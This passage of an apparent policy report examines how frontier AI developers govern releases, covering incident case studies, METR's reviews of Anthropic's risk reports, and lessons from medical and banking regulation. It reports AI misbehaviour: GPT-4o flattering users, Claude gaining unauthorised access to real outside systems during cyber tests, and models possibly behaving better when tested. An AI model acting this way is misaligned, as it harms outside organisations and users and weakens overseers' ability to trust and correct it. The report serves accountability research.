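Anthropic's framework let employees report breaches of its policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or the board. OpenAI's let employees read summaries of the advisory group's findings. Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks did not mention internal reporting, though both companies may have had separate reporting channels.

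#### Anthropic's newer policy

Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has sections on Risk Reports and their external review, including how to select reviewers and what access they get. The reports give the company's reasons for continuing to develop and release its models.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a research centre's analysis of the first version in the current series, describes an extra check. If Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests partly on *marginal risk*, the risk its model adds to what already exists, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. At Larkfield, this would apply if Calder argued that rivals already sold models just as good at hacking. Requiring approval from people outside management makes sense because companies can easily talk themselves into that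 argument, and if they all use it, the total risk can keep rising.

According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust's members hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. The company announced in July that the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had joined them. Schuett notes that the Trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors. This lets it influence the company's general direction, but replacing a director is a slow way to stop a particular release.

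The Code's separation rule could affect Anthropic, whose *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 committed it to keeping the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post in 2024, according to the website AI Productivity. If the chief science officer runs research, Anthropic could not also make him its monitoring executive and still rely on the Code's presumption, but it could give the monitoring job to another executive.

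Policies can also change faster than auditors can review them. Anthropic lists three versions of its policy that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. An auditor checking whether someone had the authority to approve a release in June would first have to find the version in force at the time.

#### Who can stop the executives?

Executives can slow their own companies down. Deutscher reports that in late November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training stage of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders said they had taken a similar step. Amodei also plans to move more than 100 engineers to safety work, which is the kind of resource Measure 8.2 covers.

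These decisions don't show what would happen if the executives wanted to continue and someone else wanted to stop. The board committees promised in the White House accord could give Meta and xAI a body their 2025 frameworks lacked, but only if the committees can reverse decisions as well as read audit reports.

### Should executives answer personally?

The Code asks companies to identify responsible people, but the EU's fines fall on the company. California doesn't require a named executive, and New York dropped its requirement to designate senior personnel. If a frontier developer's executives ignored its framework, only the company could therefore be fined, unless the executives also broke some other law.

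The main argument for personal accountability is that company fines may be too small to influence the people who decide. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation is 0.01 per cent of sales. An executive who could lose her own money or career has a stronger reason to read the full test report. Naming her in advance also makes it harder for her to deny that she made the decision. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If he is right, it is reasonable to hold them accountable for those choices.

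American law already holds executives personally responsible in the field that supplied much of the quality-system model. Under the law that covers medical devices, food and drugs, executives can be guilty of a misdemeanor if they had the authority to prevent a violation and failed to do so, even if they did not know about it. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain, over rodents in a food warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning to others. He was fined $250, but later defendants have faced much heavier penalties.

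The risk of scapegoating is a serious objection. If Larkfield made its chief risk officer answer for every release, Calder and Tickell could take the risks and leave the blame to someone without the power to stop them. Security chiefs already worry about this. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of covering up a data breach, while no executive above him faced charges. Sullivan was convicted for his own conduct, but a safety officer considering a job at an AI company might still worry about being prosecuted when more senior executives are not.

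Personal liability could also encourage more defensive paperwork. A reviewer may object to everything so that nobody can blame him later. If Pryce objected to all twenty of Larkfield's releases in a year, Calder would learn nothing from his objection to the twenty-first. Schuett adds that people may resist internal audit more strongly if they can be held personally liable for the mistakes it finds.

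Recruitment is also difficult. Few people have both the technical knowledge to run a risk team and the standing to confront a chief executive, and most of them could take a research job without such liability. Companies can offer insurance, but this weakens the incentive that liability creates. In 2021, Boeing's directors settled a shareholder lawsuit over their oversight of aircraft safety for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

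These objections are strongest against punishing people for bad outcomes, or for decisions they did not control. They are weaker against a narrower duty that requires whoever approves a release to read the evidence, hear the arguments against release and follow the company's framework. Britain's "reasonable steps" test for senior bank managers works roughly this way. AI has fewer settled standards than banking for what counts as reasonable, so a regulator would have to publish examples before it penalised anyone.

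## How have developers' own procedures held up in practice?

There are few known cases that a regulator could publish as examples of reasonable and unreasonable decisions at AI developers. Most are failures that companies disclosed themselves, often after users had noticed a problem. These cases show how procedures fail but not how often, because nobody publishes a count of the releases that reviewers stopped or improved.

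A published failure may mean that a procedure worked, as with recalls of medical devices, because someone had to find the fault and report it. Readers can learn more from how the company found the fault, how long that took and whether it fixed the cause.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company reviewed the update before release.

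OpenAI staff ran automated tests of the model's personality and of abilities such as mathematics and coding. Experts also talked to it at length, which the company called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and checked whether they preferred it.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

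The automated tests generally looked good and the trial users liked the new version. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI also had no release test for it, even though its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. A medical device maker that never tested its product against a written requirement would have broken the rules on design verification.

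The rollback procedure worked much better. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was not working as intended, and they changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Even so, many people could have used the faulty version in those days, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

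OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, invented answers and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and describe the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. In the FDA's terms, restoring the old model was a correction and the promised changes were corrective actions. A company that follows CAPA must also check that its remedy works, but OpenAI could not yet have done this when it published its account on 2 May.

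The software developer Simon Willison had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin". Willison (2025) compared the second to a good post-mortem of a computer outage. The second was more useful because it mentioned the testers' doubts, which the first had left out. But OpenAI wrote only that "we decided to launch", without naming the person or committee responsible, so an outsider still can't tell whether those doubts reached whoever made the decision.

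### xAI's unauthorised prompt change

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives with each conversation. A company can edit it in minutes, and the change immediately affects every user, so these edits need change control as much as retraining does.

At about 3:15 am on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok then repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's internal policies.

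xAI already had a procedure for this. Someone was supposed to review every prompt change, but the person who made this one had got round the review. A written rule could not prevent that. Software that refuses to publish a change until a second person approves it would have been harder to avoid.

xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing Grok's prompt without review, and a team to monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock. It also began publishing the prompts, which helps outsiders notice a bad instruction, though usually only after the chatbot has started to follow it.

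xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025). On that occasion the prompt had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A second unauthorised change within three months suggests that xAI had reversed the first without fixing its cause.

xAI gave much less detail than OpenAI had two weeks earlier. It said it had investigated thoroughly, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), but it didn't explain how the person had avoided the review or, as Engadget noted, what had happened to the staff involved. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether one employee acted alone or with a manager's approval.

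In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in replies on X. This time xAI blamed an update to its own code, which had been live for about 16 hours, and did not call the change unauthorised. Stricter access controls can block unapproved changes but do little to stop harmful ones that go through the normal process.

### Claude's break-ins during testing

In 2026, a failure occurred at Anthropic during safety tests of how well its Claude models could attack computer networks. Testers run models without their usual safeguards in such tests, because they would learn little about the skill of a model that refused to attack. The main protection for everyone else is that the model attacks a simulated network with no internet connection.

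In four of these tests, a configuration mistake left Claude connected. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, and it gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the same outside partner built all four tests.

Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It wanted to disclose them quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

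Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out the 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these. This search found the same four serious incidents and no others. An auditor might want a second opinion, since Anthropic used one of its models to judge the behaviour of others, but no team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts.

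Anthropic had no check that each test was isolated, either before it started or while it ran, so the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Its records were much better than its monitoring. It had kept the transcripts, so it could find out what had happened, whereas Larkfield had deleted its logs. The plan for an outside review also helped, because it made staff go through the evidence again.

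The company's explanation of the cause was less consistent. In a letter to Congress, which it later walked back, Anthropic described the incidents as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Its later *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

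If the configuration was the only problem, Anthropic needed to check its suppliers' work more carefully, but if the models' behaviour contributed, it also had to change how it trained them. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after the year's incidents, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

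Anthropic disclosed further failures in the Risk Report it published in August. One was an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap had gone unnoticed, and its discovery led to a less favourable rating of past risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several others, including AI agents with unmonitored, unrestricted access to sensitive resources and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. He credits Anthropic for publishing these, provided it has not left out the worst.

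### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's dangerous abilities, whatever its rivals did. Version 3 of the policy dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now uses its Risk Reports to justify going ahead.

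Under the previous version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Changing the policy therefore had to involve more people than an ordinary release decision. The board's minutes aren't public, so outsiders can't see whether a director or trustee objected, or what evidence the board considered.

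Anthropic published its reasons for the change, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin described the change as abandoning a commitment to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied in October to Calvin's wider criticism of the company. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's defence of the new policy as saying that the company needs flexibility. Amodei also listed steps that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model and putting strict biological safeguards on its models.

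Other critics have been harsher. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers' reasons included the February decision.

Anthropic's argument is coherent, but it was just as true when the company made the promise, because rivals were always likely to continue during a pause. Committing in advance prevents executives from reconsidering the question when a pause would be most expensive, and the new policy removes that safeguard. Anthropic can still choose to slow down, as it did when it delayed a training run in November, but its policy no longer requires it to.

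Calvin also criticised Anthropic for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. California's SB 53 makes a published framework binding. If the law binds Anthropic only to the compliance framework, the company could weaken its better-known policy without legal consequence.

After the February revision, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changed how it governs and reviews its risk reports, according to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026). Listing these changes beside the risk assessment is good practice, since it lets readers check whether a risk rating changed because of the models or because of a new threshold.

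### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's several reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments are the best outside evidence on how a developer judges its own models. In May 2026, METR examined the company's February report, which gave a very low rating to the risk of catastrophe from AI that automates research. It concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating (METR, 2026).

In October METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions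 in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. Those limits provide less reassurance as models become more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

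The internal report also contained examples, left out of the public version, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version would therefore have had too much confidence in the monitoring, which Anthropic's argument partly depended on.

#### More access and more redactions

Anthropic announced better terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

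In its next major study, METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the increase was due to AI. The answer affects Anthropic's governance because the company's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the study for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. It took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It neither asked for nor received access to try unreleased models.

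The study estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main statistical estimate was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

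METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and identify which findings depended on redacted evidence.

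METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. In November 2026, METR was less comfortable with what Anthropic withheld, saying that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

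This reason is plausible, and publishing ways to speed up AI research could be dangerous. The same reason also makes oversight harder, because a company has the most reason to hide the evidence that best shows how fast it is moving. A government regulator could read such material in confidence, as bank supervisors do.

#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public August report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97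 on one indicator.

Like "below threshold" at Larkfield, the public statement was accurate but left out the number. In both cases, the reader would have decided differently, or at least asked more questions, after seeing it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

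#### Can METR act as a check?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

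These ties have not stopped METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions, including three critical reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can say that a report is inadequate but can't make Anthropic rewrite it or delay a model.

Cotra, who works at METR, argued in September that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. She therefore doubts that "verifying" is the right word for the evaluators' job, and thinks they should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would gain less from hiring a friendly one. The redactions six weeks after she made this argument show how much her proposal depends on the company's consent.

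### Grades and resignations

METR's reviews cover one company in depth, while the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares several, using public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. A panel of independent experts grades each company in six areas, including governance and accountability. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got C+ overall and Google DeepMind got C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got D or D−.

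A company's legal structure and whistleblower protections count towards its governance grade. In July 2025 the institute found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing a policy is useful, but it would not have changed the outcome for GPT-4o, because its testers had already reported their doubts. The panel sees mainly what companies choose to disclose, so the grades reflect a company's stated arrangements more than how its managers respond to an objection.

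Employees know more about how developers' procedures work in practice. By early October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic in September, warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

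People who resign in protest may exaggerate or know only their own part of the company. They are also not a representative sample of staff, and satisfied colleagues rarely speak publicly. But Robinson's job gave him a close view of how OpenAI turned test results into published reports, and similar complaints are not new. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team on controlling highly capable AI, said when he left in May 2024 that safety had taken second place to products.

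An auditor with access to OpenAI could test both sides' statements. To check the company's reply, the auditor could ask for a list of the releases OpenAI delayed, with the date and reason for each delay. To check Robinson's criticism, the auditor could compare drafts of the safety reports with the published versions and ask their writers who requested each change.

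## Do rules from medicine and banking fit frontier AI?

Rules for medical device makers and banks, such as those on design verification, change control and ongoing monitoring, are meant to prevent many of the kinds of failure that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have disclosed. But regulators wrote those rules for products like infusion pumps and lending models, which differ from frontier models in ways that affect whether the rules would work.

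### The case for borrowing

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, makes the fullest argument for copying medical regulation in *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper that draws on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. The institute compares foundation models, its term for general-purpose models, with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk group. It considers the models at least as complex as these devices and more novel, and thinks they could do more widespread harm because so many other products depend on them.

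The institute credits the FDA's record to a combination of practices. The agency looks hardest at the riskiest and newest products, deals with developers early, and can demand extensive information. It also sets "approval gates", where developers must prove that a product is safe and effective before they can test it on people or sell it. A gate works best when it comes after a risk is detectable but before the risk can spread. For foundation models, the institute would put the main gate just before release, with another for high-risk uses such as medicine. Developers would also report to the regulator before, during and after training, much as device makers document their work in a quality system.

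Aboy and Minssen, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, written for Microsoft, explain that bench tests and clinical studies set a baseline for a medical device's safety and effectiveness before sale, and data from real use then inform compliance and improvements. Larkfield could treat its safeguards the same way. If the safeguards stopped 95 per cent of test attacks before release, it could compare that figure with what its monitoring found among real customers.

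Ball and Ramakrishnan think banks are a better model than drug companies. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, whereas a lapse in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They argue that AI systems are more like bank services, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them and only continuous monitoring can keep them safe. They would therefore regulate companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Possible requirements include a chief risk officer who reports to the board and independent safety auditors for the riskiest decisions, though Ball and Ramakrishnan do not endorse any particular set.

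The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to get permission before releasing a model, while Ball and Ramakrishnan want continuing supervision of the company. Quality systems, records and assigned responsibilities would be useful for both, but the most serious doubts about borrowing rules from medicine and banking are about requiring permission before release.

### Doubts about an FDA for AI

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system where a regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The power to require tests and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. The company tests more than it otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is usually higher than the company's own. The company also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust, since it will need approval for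 its next product.

This works for drugs because the regulator can identify the molecule and the company responsible for it, knows roughly what could go wrong, and would almost certainly notice a clinical trial. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions. They think the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and development and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Enforcement is difficult even in medicine. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their manufacturers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

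However, Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. The FDA's own powers took decades to develop. The 1906 drug law only let the government act against products already on sale. In 1937 a medicine made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required a safety review before sale. In 1962 it also required proof of effectiveness. AI regulators could similarly start with registration and reporting, and learn from them. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI disasters might be hard to recover from, so regulators can't rely on learning from one after it happens.

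### A model with no intended use

A device maker validates its product, and the software in its factory, for a stated use. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) examines AI that inspects high-risk devices for defects, and the manufacturer must validate the AI for that task. The Federal Reserve also advises banks to start by clearly stating a model's purpose and to consider further analysis before using it for anything else. Larkfield's customers might use its model for software, contracts and school lessons, and the company couldn't validate it separately for every use.

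The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, concluded that the FDA's approach fits finished applications best. It saw "potentially intractable challenges" in applying similar methods to the underlying model.

A regulator can avoid much of this problem by starting from harms instead of uses. Larkfield can test whether its model gives serious help with a cyberattack, whatever the customer bought it for. The EU Code of Practice takes this approach by naming four dangers that every signatory must assess. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that regulators can approve medical software with many purposes because they understand how it might hurt people, but that they don't yet understand this well enough for foundation models.

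Starting from harms therefore works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. It also does little about ordinary harms that depend on context, such as unfair scores from a hiring tool. The company selling the tool is better placed to test for those.

### A design that keeps changing

Manufacturers must revalidate inspection software whenever they change it. Zanon Diaz and colleagues therefore considered only AI models that stay fixed after deployment, because models that continue to learn fall outside current best practice.

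Bank rules have a similar limitation. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue that these rules depend on a validated model behaving much the same until its next review. They imagine a hedge fund whose trading program retrains every month and relies on an outside supplier's language model. If the supplier updates the language model, the fund's investments could become riskier even though every component passes its own checks. Many investment firms seem unprepared for this. Of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI in regulatory filings, only 24 reported a formal governance policy, though others may have had one without mentioning it.

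Frequent changes also make it harder to learn from experience. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. If Larkfield receives a hundred incident reports about twelve versions of its model, some of the reports may not apply to the version now on sale.

The FDA's predetermined change control plans offer a partial solution for changes that a developer can foresee. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a way to handle other changes without defining a "new" model. A developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it was training, storing or offering. It would also report in between on major decisions likely to increase capabilities or risks substantially. Such a rule could cover Larkfield's late retraining, but only if somebody noticed its effect.

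This is easier for software than for physical devices. Larkfield could automatically rerun its forty test attacks on every version and block the release of any that had not passed. Aldridge and Krawciw propose alarms that run continuously and go off when a trading system drifts from its validated behaviour, but they have demonstrated the calculations only on artificial data. Constant change is a good reason not to rely on an annual review, but it makes change control more necessary.

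### Tests without agreed methods

Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like, how to measure it and roughly how often to expect it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI testers have no comparable knowledge of catastrophic risks. Testers look for problems they can imagine. Regulators did the same before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests of American mortgage companies did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI tests can also mislead if a model saw the questions during training or behaves better when it is being tested.

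Rare failures are hard to rule out even with a good test. Zanon Diaz and colleagues describe a formula that manufacturers use to decide how many trials an inspection method must pass without a mistake:

number of trials = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(reliability)

To be 95 per cent confident that an inspection catches at least 99 per cent of defects, a manufacturer needs 299 trials with no misses. To be equally confident that its safeguards fail less than once in a million dangerous requests, Larkfield would need about three million trials without a failure. A computer could run that many, but the result would hold only if the trial requests resembled real ones. Attackers keep changing the wording until something works and then share it, so their requests aren't a random sample.

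Medicine has partly solved a similar problem by using *surrogate endpoints*, measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about. A cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink, because waiting to see who survives would take years. In tests of dangerous AI capabilities, completing a simulated attack similarly stands in for being able to break into a hospital's network. But surrogates can be badly wrong. In the late 1980s, a large American trial found that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths. AI regulators would therefore need to check regularly whether test scores predict real misuse.

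The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests starting with light approval requirements and strong transparency rules, then tightening approval as testing improves. Organisational rules can be useful before then. For example, a rule can require Larkfield to decide in advance how it will treat repeated runs, and to report all of them, even if the test of hacking skill is imperfect.

### Harm before anything goes on sale

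A check before release doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own work. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on financial markets. They also describe two models that are more dangerous together than apart, a highly capable agent without secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Reviewing each product separately could miss the danger.

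Unfinished models also pose a theft risk that unfinished drugs mostly do not. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug is usually shelved and few people would want to steal it. A thief who copied Larkfield's unreleased model could start using it immediately.

Medical regulators can act before a product goes on sale. The FDA must approve the design of clinical research on the riskiest devices before the research begins, and AI regulators could likewise act before a large training run. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require developers to notify the regulator of such runs. Carpenter and Ezell raise the stricter possibility of requiring approval for the runs, or for operating the data centres where they take place.

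Banking is a more direct precedent, because most bank models are for internal use and supervisors generally expect banks to validate them before first use. An AI developer could do the same with its own research tools. The main change would be to count harm to people outside the company, which the American definition of model risk leaves out. New York will soon require large developers to report regularly on risks from internal use.

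### Failures too rare to learn from

A bank can find out that a model is wrong by back-testing it. A developer that predicts a very low risk of catastrophe gets no such feedback, because years without a disaster are consistent with both a tiny risk and a large one.

Under the manufacturers' formula, a good record proves little. Suppose ten developers each operate for three years without a catastrophe, or thirty developer-years in total. If each developer-year counts as one trial, an analyst could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk was below about 10 per cent per developer per year. Even that limit assumes that the risk stays constant, although each new model may be more capable than the last.

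Developers can learn from smaller failures instead. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers and companies that build on their models to disclose incidents, including near misses. For example, Anthropic's accidental break-ins during testing provided evidence about its models and controls without causing a catastrophe. But Carpenter and Ezell warn, based on decades of experience with medical incident reports, that building a standard way to collect and compare such evidence takes considerable time and money.

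Developers could also use banks' outcomes analysis for the more common failures. Larkfield could predict that one in a thousand attempted attacks would get past its safeguards, and check this every month against a sample of customer activity. If the real figure were one in fifty, the company would know that its tests had understated the failure rate. It still wouldn't know how likely one of those attacks was to shut down a hospital.

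### A shortage of independent experts

The FDA had about 18,000 staff in 2022 and a budget of $8 billion in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Carpenter and Ezell put the number of American bank examiners at over 60,000. No AI regulator has anything close to that capacity, and many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

Even well-staffed regulators depend on industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites evidence that about a quarter of FDA advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period. The consultancy McKinsey advised the FDA on opioid policy while opioid manufacturers were paying the firm to help sell their drugs.

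Frontier AI needs fewer inspectors than medicine or banking because it has so few companies. Britain's nuclear regulator has about 700 staff, and an AI regulator of that size could assign 70 people to each of ten developers, far more than METR could spare for its study of Anthropic. Recruiting enough good people would be harder than funding the posts, since developers can offer large salaries and interesting work. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends charging AI companies compulsory fees, which could help a regulator pay competitive salaries without letting any company choose its own inspector.

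### Do quality systems make products safer?

A more general objection applies to medicine and banking as well as AI. A quality system shows that a company follows its procedures consistently, but this doesn't show that the procedures are good. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's control systems because these are easier to check than the quality of its work. The organisation then puts its effort into being easy to audit. When something goes wrong, people tend to call for more auditing, which can make the problem worse. Power based this argument on his interpretation of how auditing had spread, especially in British public services, and did not measure how often audits fail.

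American frontier AI laws are open to the same criticism, because developers write the frameworks they must follow. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, complained in mid-2026 that no American law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It said each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own commitments in the previous two years.

Research on management standards has found clearer benefits for business than for safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

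Matching can't fully separate the effect of the standard from the kind of company that adopts it. A well-run company may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to survive. The study also did not measure whether ISO 9001 made products safer, and worker injuries are quite different from product faults.

The evidence for outside inspection is stronger. In a 2012 study, Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces that California had randomly selected for safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and injury costs by 26 per cent more, with no detectable loss of jobs. Because the selection was random, better management at the inspected workplaces is unlikely to explain the difference.

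Who chooses the auditor also matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The result gives good reason to worry about any AI bill that lets a developer choose its own verifier, although catastrophic risk is far harder to measure than chimney smoke.

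These studies suggest that Power's objection is strongest when a company's own paperwork is the only check. Regulators can require paperwork and also send inspectors to compare it with what the company actually does, as the FDA does when it inspects a factory. This is much harder if the company has no records.

### Cost and the advantage to large companies

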